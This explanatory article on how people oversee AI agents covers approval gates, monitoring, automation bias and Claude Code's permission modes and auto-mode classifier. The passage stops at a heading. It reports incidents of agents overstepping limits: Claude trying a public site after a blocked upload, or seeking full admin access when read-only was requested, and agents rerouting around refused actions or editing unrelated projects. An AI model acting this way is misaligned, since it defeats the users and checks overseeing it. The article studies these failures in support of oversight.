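# Human-in-the-loop AI agent systems in practice

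## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of an AI agent?

In a human-in-the-loop AI agent system, software carries out a task over several steps with input or decisions from a person. For example, a programmer allows or refuses a command that a coding assistant has proposed, a remote employee advises a driverless taxi that has stopped behind a fallen tree, or a support worker takes over a complaint that a chat system could not settle. All three people are "in the loop" in the ordinary sense, but they differ greatly in what they can see, how long they have to act, and how much they can prevent.

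An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This excludes simple chatbots, because their language model does not control the order of the work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines agents by their self-direction, meaning that the model works out how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

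A *tool call* is one action an agent takes through a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. The language model only produces text. Some of that text is a request in a set format, which ordinary software around the model reads and carries out. A company can put a person between the request and its execution.

### One refund, four arrangements

A customer tells an online shop that her $180 coffee grinder arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and reads the refund policy, which changes nothing, and then calls a function that sends $180 to her card. OpenAI advises builders to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as whether it only reads data or also writes it, whether its actions can be undone, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

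A person could enter this task at several points. The possibilities differ in who or what starts the person's involvement, what the person sees, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they don't.

With an *approval gate*, a preset rule makes the agent stop until a person allows or refuses its next action. The shop requires a signature for every refund above $100, so the software holds the call and sends a request to an employee. She sees the proposed action and whatever else the designers chose to show her, which may be the customer's photo of the cracked grinder or just a single line with an amount and two buttons. She can in principle take her time, but a customer is waiting and there are forty more requests in the queue. If she does not answer, no money moves, unless a designer has added a timeout that approves the refund automatically.

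Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude can read a calendar freely but needs permission to send an invitation. The company acknowledges that a task with dozens of actions produces dozens of prompts, and that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore also has a mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before Claude acts. The user still gives approval, but sees the overall strategy instead of a single step, and agrees to actions before their exact form is decided.

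*Escalation* means that the system hands a case, or a question about it, to a person. Suppose the photo shows a grinder that the shop has never sold. The agent cannot match it to the order, and after a few failed attempts it passes the conversation to a member of staff. OpenAI recommends a fixed limit on retries so that the handover does not depend only on the model's judgement. The employee can see the earlier conversation if the handover includes it. She has minutes to reply on live chat and perhaps a day by email. If nobody picks the case up, it stays open and the customer gets no answer.

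Sometimes the agent only asks a person a question and then continues the task by itself. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent has no information about the limit, so it asks the traveller whether it should fetch the expense policy. Escalation only works if someone or something detects the problem. An agent that misreads the refund policy and shows no sign of doubt will pay out the wrong amount without asking anyone. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause, but an agent that pauses at every possible question loses most of its usefulness.

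In *monitoring*, a person watches the system work and can interrupt it, but need not approve each action. The employee now has a screen that shows refunds as the agent issues them. She has to decide to step in herself, either because she notices something odd or because an alarm goes off. She must act before the payment becomes final, which may take only seconds. If she does nothing, or has gone for coffee, the money goes out, whereas an ordinary approval gate would hold the refund until she approved it.

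Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and let the agent run, but they also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news summary of research by Anthropic.

*After-the-fact review* means that a person checks finished work before or after it takes effect. For example, a supervisor opens fifty of the day's nine hundred refunds in the evening, prompted by a schedule, a random sample or a customer's complaint. She has hours or days to review them. She can read the full record and compare cases, so she may notice that the agent has been paying every claim that mentions an allergy. If she never looks, refunds already paid are not reversed. A shop can also hold the day's payments until she approves the batch, so that none go out if she doesn't act. Software teams often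 work in this second way, with a colleague reading the agent's finished code change before it joins the product.

| | Who or what starts it | What the person sees | How long they have | If they do not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A rule set in advance | One proposed action, or a plan | Until they answer or a timeout runs out | The action does not happen, unless a timeout allows it |
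| Escalation | The agent, or a limit on failed attempts | A hard case and its history, or one question | Minutes to days | The case, or the step in question, waits |
| Monitoring | The person, or an alarm | A stream of actions in progress | Often seconds | The action goes ahead |
| After-the-fact review | A schedule, a sample or a complaint | Finished work, often many cases together | Hours to days | The result stands, or waits if release depends on the review |

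Most real systems mix these. The same shop might pay refunds under $20 automatically and review a sample afterwards, require a person's approval for larger ones, and have the agent escalate any it cannot match. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Participants set limits in advance, followed the work live and reviewed it afterwards. How closely they checked depended on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. Limits set in advance, such as the $100 threshold, determine which cases a person sees, though they do not themselves involve a person in any particular case.

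The information shown to the person in the loop deserves more skepticism than it usually gets. The practitioners in the study understood agents mainly through what they could observe directly, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were much less sure about decisions and data use they couldn't see. Salerno and colleagues also point to older research on phone permissions and browser warnings, where showing people a prompt did not guarantee that they understood the request or weighed its consequences.

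### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels are common in writing about agents. In the narrow sense, a human is *in the loop* when the agent pauses and cannot continue without a human decision. A human is *on the loop* when the agent keeps running while the person monitors it and can step in. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody takes part while the system works. In the broad sense, "human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person's input or decision is part of how the system does its work, including all four versions of the refund desk.

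Beyond these three, the terms are less consistent. In the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec, Scott Brinker adds "at the edge" for escalation, "before the loop" for setting objectives and limits, and "after the loop" for audits. Red Hat, a software company, lists ten such labels. It places audits "behind" the loop and counts a chatbot that escalates a difficult query as "in the loop", whereas Brinker would place it at the edge. Two firms could describe identical refund desks differently, so a reader would learn more from the answers to the four questions than from either label.

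The narrow label also doesn't cover what the person knows or how much effort they put into the decision. Brinker compares a summer intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box with a specialist of 20 years' experience who spends 45 minutes on an ambiguous decision. Both are in the loop, because the label means only that the agent waits for a person. Brinker treats expertise and effort as separate quantities. Checking that a refund matches the order number takes little of either, while deciding whether to refund a large client outside the policy, when refusing may mean losing the account, takes a lot of both.

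He also proposes a rule of thumb for assigning people: more uncertainty calls for more effort, graver consequences call for more expertise, and an action that is easy to undo needs less close supervision. He does not test the rule, but it explains why a shop might sensibly review $15 refunds once a week and send a $15,000 refund to a manager.

### Levels of automation

In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale for dividing work between people and computers, running from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Two neighbouring steps in the middle matter a good deal for agents. At one, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts anyway. On a screen the two can look almost the same, with a proposed refund and a button, but if the employee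 is busy and doesn't respond, the refund goes through only at the second step.

A single scale of automation still doesn't show which parts of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the refund case with an approval gate, the agent fetches the order and analyses the claim without help, then proposes a decision that the employee can overrule. Once she agrees, the software sends the money. Calling this system "70% automated" would be meaningless and would obscure the fact that she bases her decision on information the agent selected.

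Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, and only then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They reasoned that automation changes what people do and can put new demands on them, though a designer might imagine that it only takes work away.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* applies this way of thinking to current systems by defining five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its most useful point is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before every action. Removing people from the loop is therefore still a decision someone makes, even as models improve.

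### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known warning about what happens to the people who remain after a process is automated. It examines process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where machines run normal operations and a human operator stands by for abnormal ones. Bainbridge argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary and usually hard collection, and they come down to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

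Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After watching a machine run the plant for long enough, the expert may handle it like a novice. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often and learn a process properly only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.

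This is worse when the operator has to take over, because something has probably gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring the machine is no easier. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the company installed the machine because it does the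 job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check the machine. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Automation leaves people the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the largest investment in training that human. Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice where that was impractical, automatic shutdown where stopping costs little, and machines that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control.

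Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies of industrial plants and cockpits, and parts of it fit a refund desk poorly. A refund can wait while a clerk thinks, and Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is rushing them, so the time available matters most. The half-hour limit applies to watching displays where little happens, while an agent that produces a flood of text poses a different problem. But her point about practice carries over easily. If the agent settles every routine claim, such as a cracked grinder, a new employee sees only the unusual cases and never handles the ordinary ones that would have taught her to recognize them.

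### Catch rate and automation bias

Whether a person in the loop makes a system safer depends largely on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong or harmful actions that a check stops. If an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 30 of them wrong, and the employee blocks 6 of the 30, her catch rate is 20%. The approval rate is a poor substitute because it doesn't distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones. If she refuses 30 refunds in all, her approval rate is 97% whether she refused the 30 wrong ones or 6 wrong ones and 24 valid ones.

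Catch rates fall short partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For example, the employee reads the agent's summary, "item arrived damaged, eligible for refund", and clicks to approve, even though the attached photo shows an intact grinder and she has the power to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers at an approval gate stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The company commissioned the study while preparing to replace that gate with an automated check.

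## How much do deployed agents rely on people?

Most agents that companies had deployed by late 2025 took only a few steps before a person got involved. The best evidence for this from outside the companies that sell the leading models is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and 6 running a pilot.

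The survey drew 306 responses, and the main results use the 86 that described a system clearly in production or in a pilot. (A later conference abstract for *Measuring Agents in Production* gives 86 as the size of the survey.) Every question was optional, so each result is based on fewer than 86 answers.

| What respondents reported about their agent | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| It runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
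| It runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check its output, possibly alongside other methods | 74% | 31 |
| Its main users are people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |

The step counts are the most useful of these figures. An agent that looks up an order, reads the refund policy and drafts a reply has taken about three steps, so a limit of ten allows a short task. (The study's abstract gives the limit as "at most 10" and the body as "fewer than 10", but the difference hardly matters here.) Research prototypes ran for many more steps. Pan and colleagues think teams experiment with autonomy and then reduce it once real users are involved, though the prototypes and the deployed agents were different systems.

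The 74% figure is weaker evidence of reliance on people than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes these agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so the 23 of 31 who selected human checking did not necessarily rely on it most. About half also had a language model grade the output. "Evaluation" here includes tests before launch as well as checks during use, and the figure doesn't show what share of an agent's live actions a person reviews. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

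The figure of about 93% with human users describes who receives the agents' output. Pan and colleagues argue that human users make direct oversight possible. That is reasonable for the 52% of agents that mainly serve a company's own employees, such as one that prepares insurance authorizations for nurses. It is less convincing for the 40% that serve outside customers, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund usually can't see the policy that contradicts it.

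In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the work in advance and left the agent to complete each part. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates faults in running software but can only read data. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. Some teams had a second model score the agent's confidence in each answer. They sent low-scoring answers to experts and pulled a random sample of high-scoring ones for checking. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sealed test environment.

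Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts at large technology companies, then widened the search. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, at an industry meetup, in an online course and on social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and all worked for companies willing to talk. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because people who attend agent summits probably build more ambitious systems than the average firm does, but companies that run agents with almost no supervision may be less willing to describe them to researchers. Half the teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which have all since been replaced.

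### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what agents did rather than their builders' descriptions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the interface through which other firms' agents send requests to Claude, and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

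Anthropic could not link API requests into sessions, so it judged each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. This makes it easy to miss harm that builds up over several calls. For example, an agent can leak a customer list by reading it, copying it to a file and uploading the file, and each of those three calls looks ordinary. Counting calls also gives long jobs more weight. A coding agent that edits files in 200 calls counts 100 times as much as an agent that settles a refund in two. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the 73% describes programming more than refund desks or clinics.

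When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that screens users' posts handles plenty of text written by people who aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But it can also miss human involvement. If an agent drafts refunds and an employee approves them the next morning in the shop's own software, Anthropic has no record of the approval. The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the calls, and the real share could be higher or lower.

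People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring the harder tasks.

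Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

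Turn length is a rough guide to supervision, because a 45-second turn may mean that someone is watching closely or just that they asked for a small fix. Approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

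Anthropic interprets these figures as a shift from approval gates to monitoring, which is plausible, but other factors could produce the same pattern. The default settings at the time required manual approval, and some users may have taken a while to find out how to turn it off. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusual, so some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product.

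Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

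### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If this is true, companies could remove some human supervision with little downside, and having a person approve every step is partly a habit left over from when models were weaker.

Anthropic supports its claim that practice lags behind capability partly by comparing Claude Code use with tests by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes at the time of the comparison. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is the time the software ran. An agent that finished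 a five-hour human job in 42 minutes would match both figures without any lag between practice and capability. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable and writes in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them, but its main text still says that together they suggest such a lag.

The 50% success rate matters even more. If a company gives an agent 100 jobs of this size, it should expect about 50 to fail, and someone has to find out which ones. A manager would still need to check the work, even if the agent spent four hours on every job without a pause. METR's tests also run in an idealized setting where the model's mistakes have no real consequences. Before removing its reviewers, a firm would need to know the length of task that the agent completes almost every time, which is shorter than the length it completes half the time.

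Anthropic also argues that better models can't fully explain why the longest turns grew, because the growth was steady instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements could also have contributed. This is a fair point about causes, but turn length doesn't measure the quality of the work, so it can't show that earlier models would have handled longer turns well.

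The other argument is based on how Anthropic's own employees use Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the best evidence of the three because it includes results. However, Claude judged the success, and the product was improving throughout. If people intervened less because the agent got better, they were keeping pace with its abilities rather than lagging behind them.

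*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), an evaluation of leading models on realistic tasks, offers a simpler explanation for the ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found. It argues that firms restrict agents because the models are not yet reliable enough for long unsupervised work. Models have improved since the evaluation appeared in January 2026, so the argument may now apply to fewer tasks. But both explanations can hold at once. An agent that sorts files in a folder with a backup probably needs less supervision than it gets, while one that issues large refunds may already have too little. Anthropic's data support the modest claim that there is an overhang on low-risk work that is easy to undo, but they don't measure its size. Measuring it would require running the same agent with more and with less supervision on comparable work and counting the mistakes that get through.

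### Is reliance on people falling?

In programming, people approve fewer individual actions than they did a year ago, but they still decide most of what the agent should do. There isn't enough evidence to tell for other kinds of work.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had bypassed the prompts or told Claude not to ask again about commands. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier allows or blocks each action. The company published these figures to justify that change, so it had reason to choose figures that make manual approval look outdated.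 But they record what users did, which is harder to slant than an opinion poll.

People are also giving agents larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Its weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. OpenAI separately estimates that over 70% of users in May gave Codex a task that would take a person more than an hour. The task-size figures are model-based estimates of what users requested, not of what Codex completed. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and several also held university posts.

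More than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. This probably changes supervision more than the length of any single task does. Someone with one agent can read each command before it runs, but someone with three or four has to let most commands run unwatched and look at the results. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's heaviest internal users as people who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work. These employees' use of Codex is not typical of the average office. Almost all of them use it every week, while outside the company 17.3% of people with business accounts, and fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts, had used it in the previous four weeks.

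Developers' own accounts are more cautious. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. These increases are uncertain because the two surveys may have reached different mixes of people. The later one was much smaller, and respondents to the annual survey choose to take part and hear about it mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and emails, according to Our World in Data.

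Both kinds of evidence can be right. A programmer might let an agent run tests and edit files for ten minutes without a prompt, then read every changed line before it is added to the product. She could honestly say she never uses autopilot. Counts of approvals don't include review that happens after the work is done.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring what people still contribute. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. Users also scrutinize plans more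 than single actions. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests for permission.

The user's knowledge also mattered. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and estimated value, so it is less likely that experts simply chose easier work, although Claude rated both expertise and success. The agents in these sessions evidently still depended on someone who understood the problem, even when that person wrote none of the code. But the study leaves out non-interactive use, where software starts the agent and nobody may be watching. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and reliance on people is likely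 to be lowest there.

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers' attitudes. Fortune (2025) reports a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders from July 2025, in which 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the research. PYMNTS (2026) found that the share of chief product officers at large companies who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Working practices at large companies rarely change that much in three months, so the drop more likely reflects a shift in mood or in who answered. Executives who are open to giving agents more permissions may not have done so yet.

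## How do software teams and AI laboratories share work with agents?

Software teams increasingly let an automated check approve an agent's individual actions, while people focus on reviewing the plan and the finished change. The agent can then work with fewer interruptions, but reviewers receive far more finished work.

### From instruction to finished change

Suppose the online shop from the refund example discovers that its refunds leave out the delivery charge. A programmer opens Claude Code, describes the fault and asks for a fix. She starts in plan mode, so Claude must propose a plan and get her approval before editing anything. According to an older copy of *Choose a permission mode*, she can then let Claude continue in auto mode, accept its edits automatically, review each edit by hand, or send the plan back with comments for another round of planning. Her answer also determines how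 closely she will supervise the rest of the job.

She decides to review by hand. Claude can still read files without asking, but it needs her permission for most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. In one request, Claude shows her a change to the refund formula. In another, it asks to run the tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected result, such as $192 for a $180 grinder with $12 delivery. If a test fails, Claude reads the error, changes the code and tries again. Tests give the agent feedback without taking up anyone's time, but they only cover what somebody thought to check. If the agent misunderstood the task and then wrote the test itself, the test may contain the same mistake and pass.

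Once the tests pass, Claude submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits to the team's shared code. A colleague reads the old and new lines side by side, then comments, asks for changes or approves. Somebody then *merges* the change, which makes it part of the product.

Permission prompts and the final review protect against different mistakes. The colleague who reviews the finished code can catch a wrong refund formula before it affects any customer, so nobody needs to approve each edit to the formula. But if Claude ran a command that wiped the customer database while it was working, the review would come too late. A team that drops permission prompts because someone reviews the code anyway is still exposed to any damage the agent does while it works.

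### Permission rules, sandboxes and bypass settings

Claude Code offers six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes them roughly as follows.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Code the user is reviewing as it changes |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Exploring code before changing it |
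| Auto | Everything, subject to background safety checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Users can also add their own rules. An *allow rule* lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, an *ask rule* always prompts the user, and a *deny rule* always blocks the command. Deny rules hold even in bypass mode, so a programmer who never wants an agent to delete whole folders can forbid it with a single rule.

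Allow rules are easy to make too broad because they specify how a command begins, not what it will do. A rule that permits every command starting with "python" lets an agent run tests, but also scripts that delete files or send data to a stranger. Anthropic reports that nearly half of command-line users had written an allow rule by June 2026, and that broad rules were common among them. It found that 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar programs that had much the same effect. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule in effect let the agent run any command; if they are only of those with a rule, about half did.

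A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach, no matter who approved them. Claude Code users can let commands run in its built-in sandbox without a permission prompt, because the damage they could do is limited. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. For instance, if the shop's tests need to contact a payment service, the programmer has to allow the connection.

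That effort helps explain the appeal of bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts but keeps a few, such as the one before a command that would delete critical folders. Anthropic tells people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, and the command-line option that turns it on includes the word "dangerously". The quarter of sessions that started without prompts in June 2026 used this mode. That figure includes both sessions in sealed containers, where bypassing prompts is reasonable, and sessions on laptops that store passwords, so it doesn't show how many people were taking a serious risk.

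### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces the person at the approval gate with a second AI model, the *classifier*. Anthropic first released it as a research preview for teams (on March 24, 2026, according to the third-party guide claudefa.st). From August 14, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same plans.

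In auto mode, Claude Code first checks each action Claude proposes against the user's rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that deny rules still block actions, ask rules prompt the user, and allow rules let actions through. Auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any code, because they would let commands bypass the classifier entirely.

If no rule settles the question, the classifier judges from the conversation whether the proposed action fits the user's request. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code sometimes supplies extra facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved edits, for example, the classifier receives a list of the edits that would be lost, and before a code upload it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic designed it never to approve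 sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Most actions pass without a prompt to the user. When the classifier blocks something, Claude either finds another route or asks the user. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the employee what to do. In another incident, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

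Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This limit is sensible because repeated blocks could mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier is wrongly blocking a legitimate task, and the user is usually the best judge of which. But by then the user may have been doing something else for an hour, much like Bainbridge's plant operator, who is called in by an alarm without knowing the current state of the process.

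Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment, and that it sometimes blocks harmless actions. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on.

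For *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic interviewed engineers at three of its customers. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose satisfied customers, so these examples are weak evidence of typical use. Still, all three engineers kept a person in the loop for actions that would reach live systems or other people, which a later code review could not undo.

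Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which is close to what anyone would expect with most of the prompts removed. Anthropic adds that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more pull requests. That increase could partly reflect who chooses auto mode, since a programmer who already runs four agents has more reason to switch than one who uses an agent twice a week.

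OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting called Auto-review and a Full Access mode that resembles bypass. Codex also relies on a sandbox policy. Salerno and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as giving the agent more freedom inside a defined workspace and requiring additional approval to go beyond it. Anthropic commissioned a test of how well auto mode and Auto-review resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and auto mode did better. The test covered only one part of a permission system's job, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result.

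### How developers decide what to allow

Designers of automated checks have to guess what users would have permitted. Salerno and colleagues asked users about this in interviews between June and August 2026 and in a follow-up survey. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. About four in five were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when the request had clear limits. 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it root access, which means complete control of the machine. Only 23% ruled out deletion altogether, perhaps because a programmer with a backup can restore a deleted file but can't make a leaked password secret again. One interviewee relied on backups and version history to reverse deletions, though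 he also recalled an agent asking to delete an entire C drive.

Two thirds of developers were also less likely to approve a request that did not make sense for the task, even if the same action would have been fine on another day. This is harder to write as a rule than "allow edits in this folder", because a rule like "allow edits that I would recognize as part of fixing the refund page" requires a judgement about intent. The auto mode classifier attempts to make that judgement.

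When asked how they handle permission requests, 48% of respondents said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said in the same survey that they paid close attention to permissions. Judging by their more specific answers, people seem to overestimate how careful they are, and observing them would probably lower the figures further. One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline he would generate the code without reading it, test it later and ship it if it worked.

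Salerno and colleagues argue that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. A programmer may click "allow" forty times on a Friday afternoon only because she wants to go home, and a system that learns from her clicks may wrongly treat them as a sign that she trusts the agent.

Several interviewees had also seen *overreach*, in which an agent's action goes beyond the task it was given. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. Another refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and tried a different approach, and he couldn't tell whether that approach involved anything he had refused to allow.

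Auto mode has the same ambiguity, since it is designed to look for another route after a block. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file might mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs the password". Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean.

These findings come from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong feelings about permissions were probably more likely to answer. The broad pattern is still believable. Developers care about how much an action can affect, whether it can be reversed and whether it fits the task, which matches what the designers of auto mode chose to check.

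### The work moves to review

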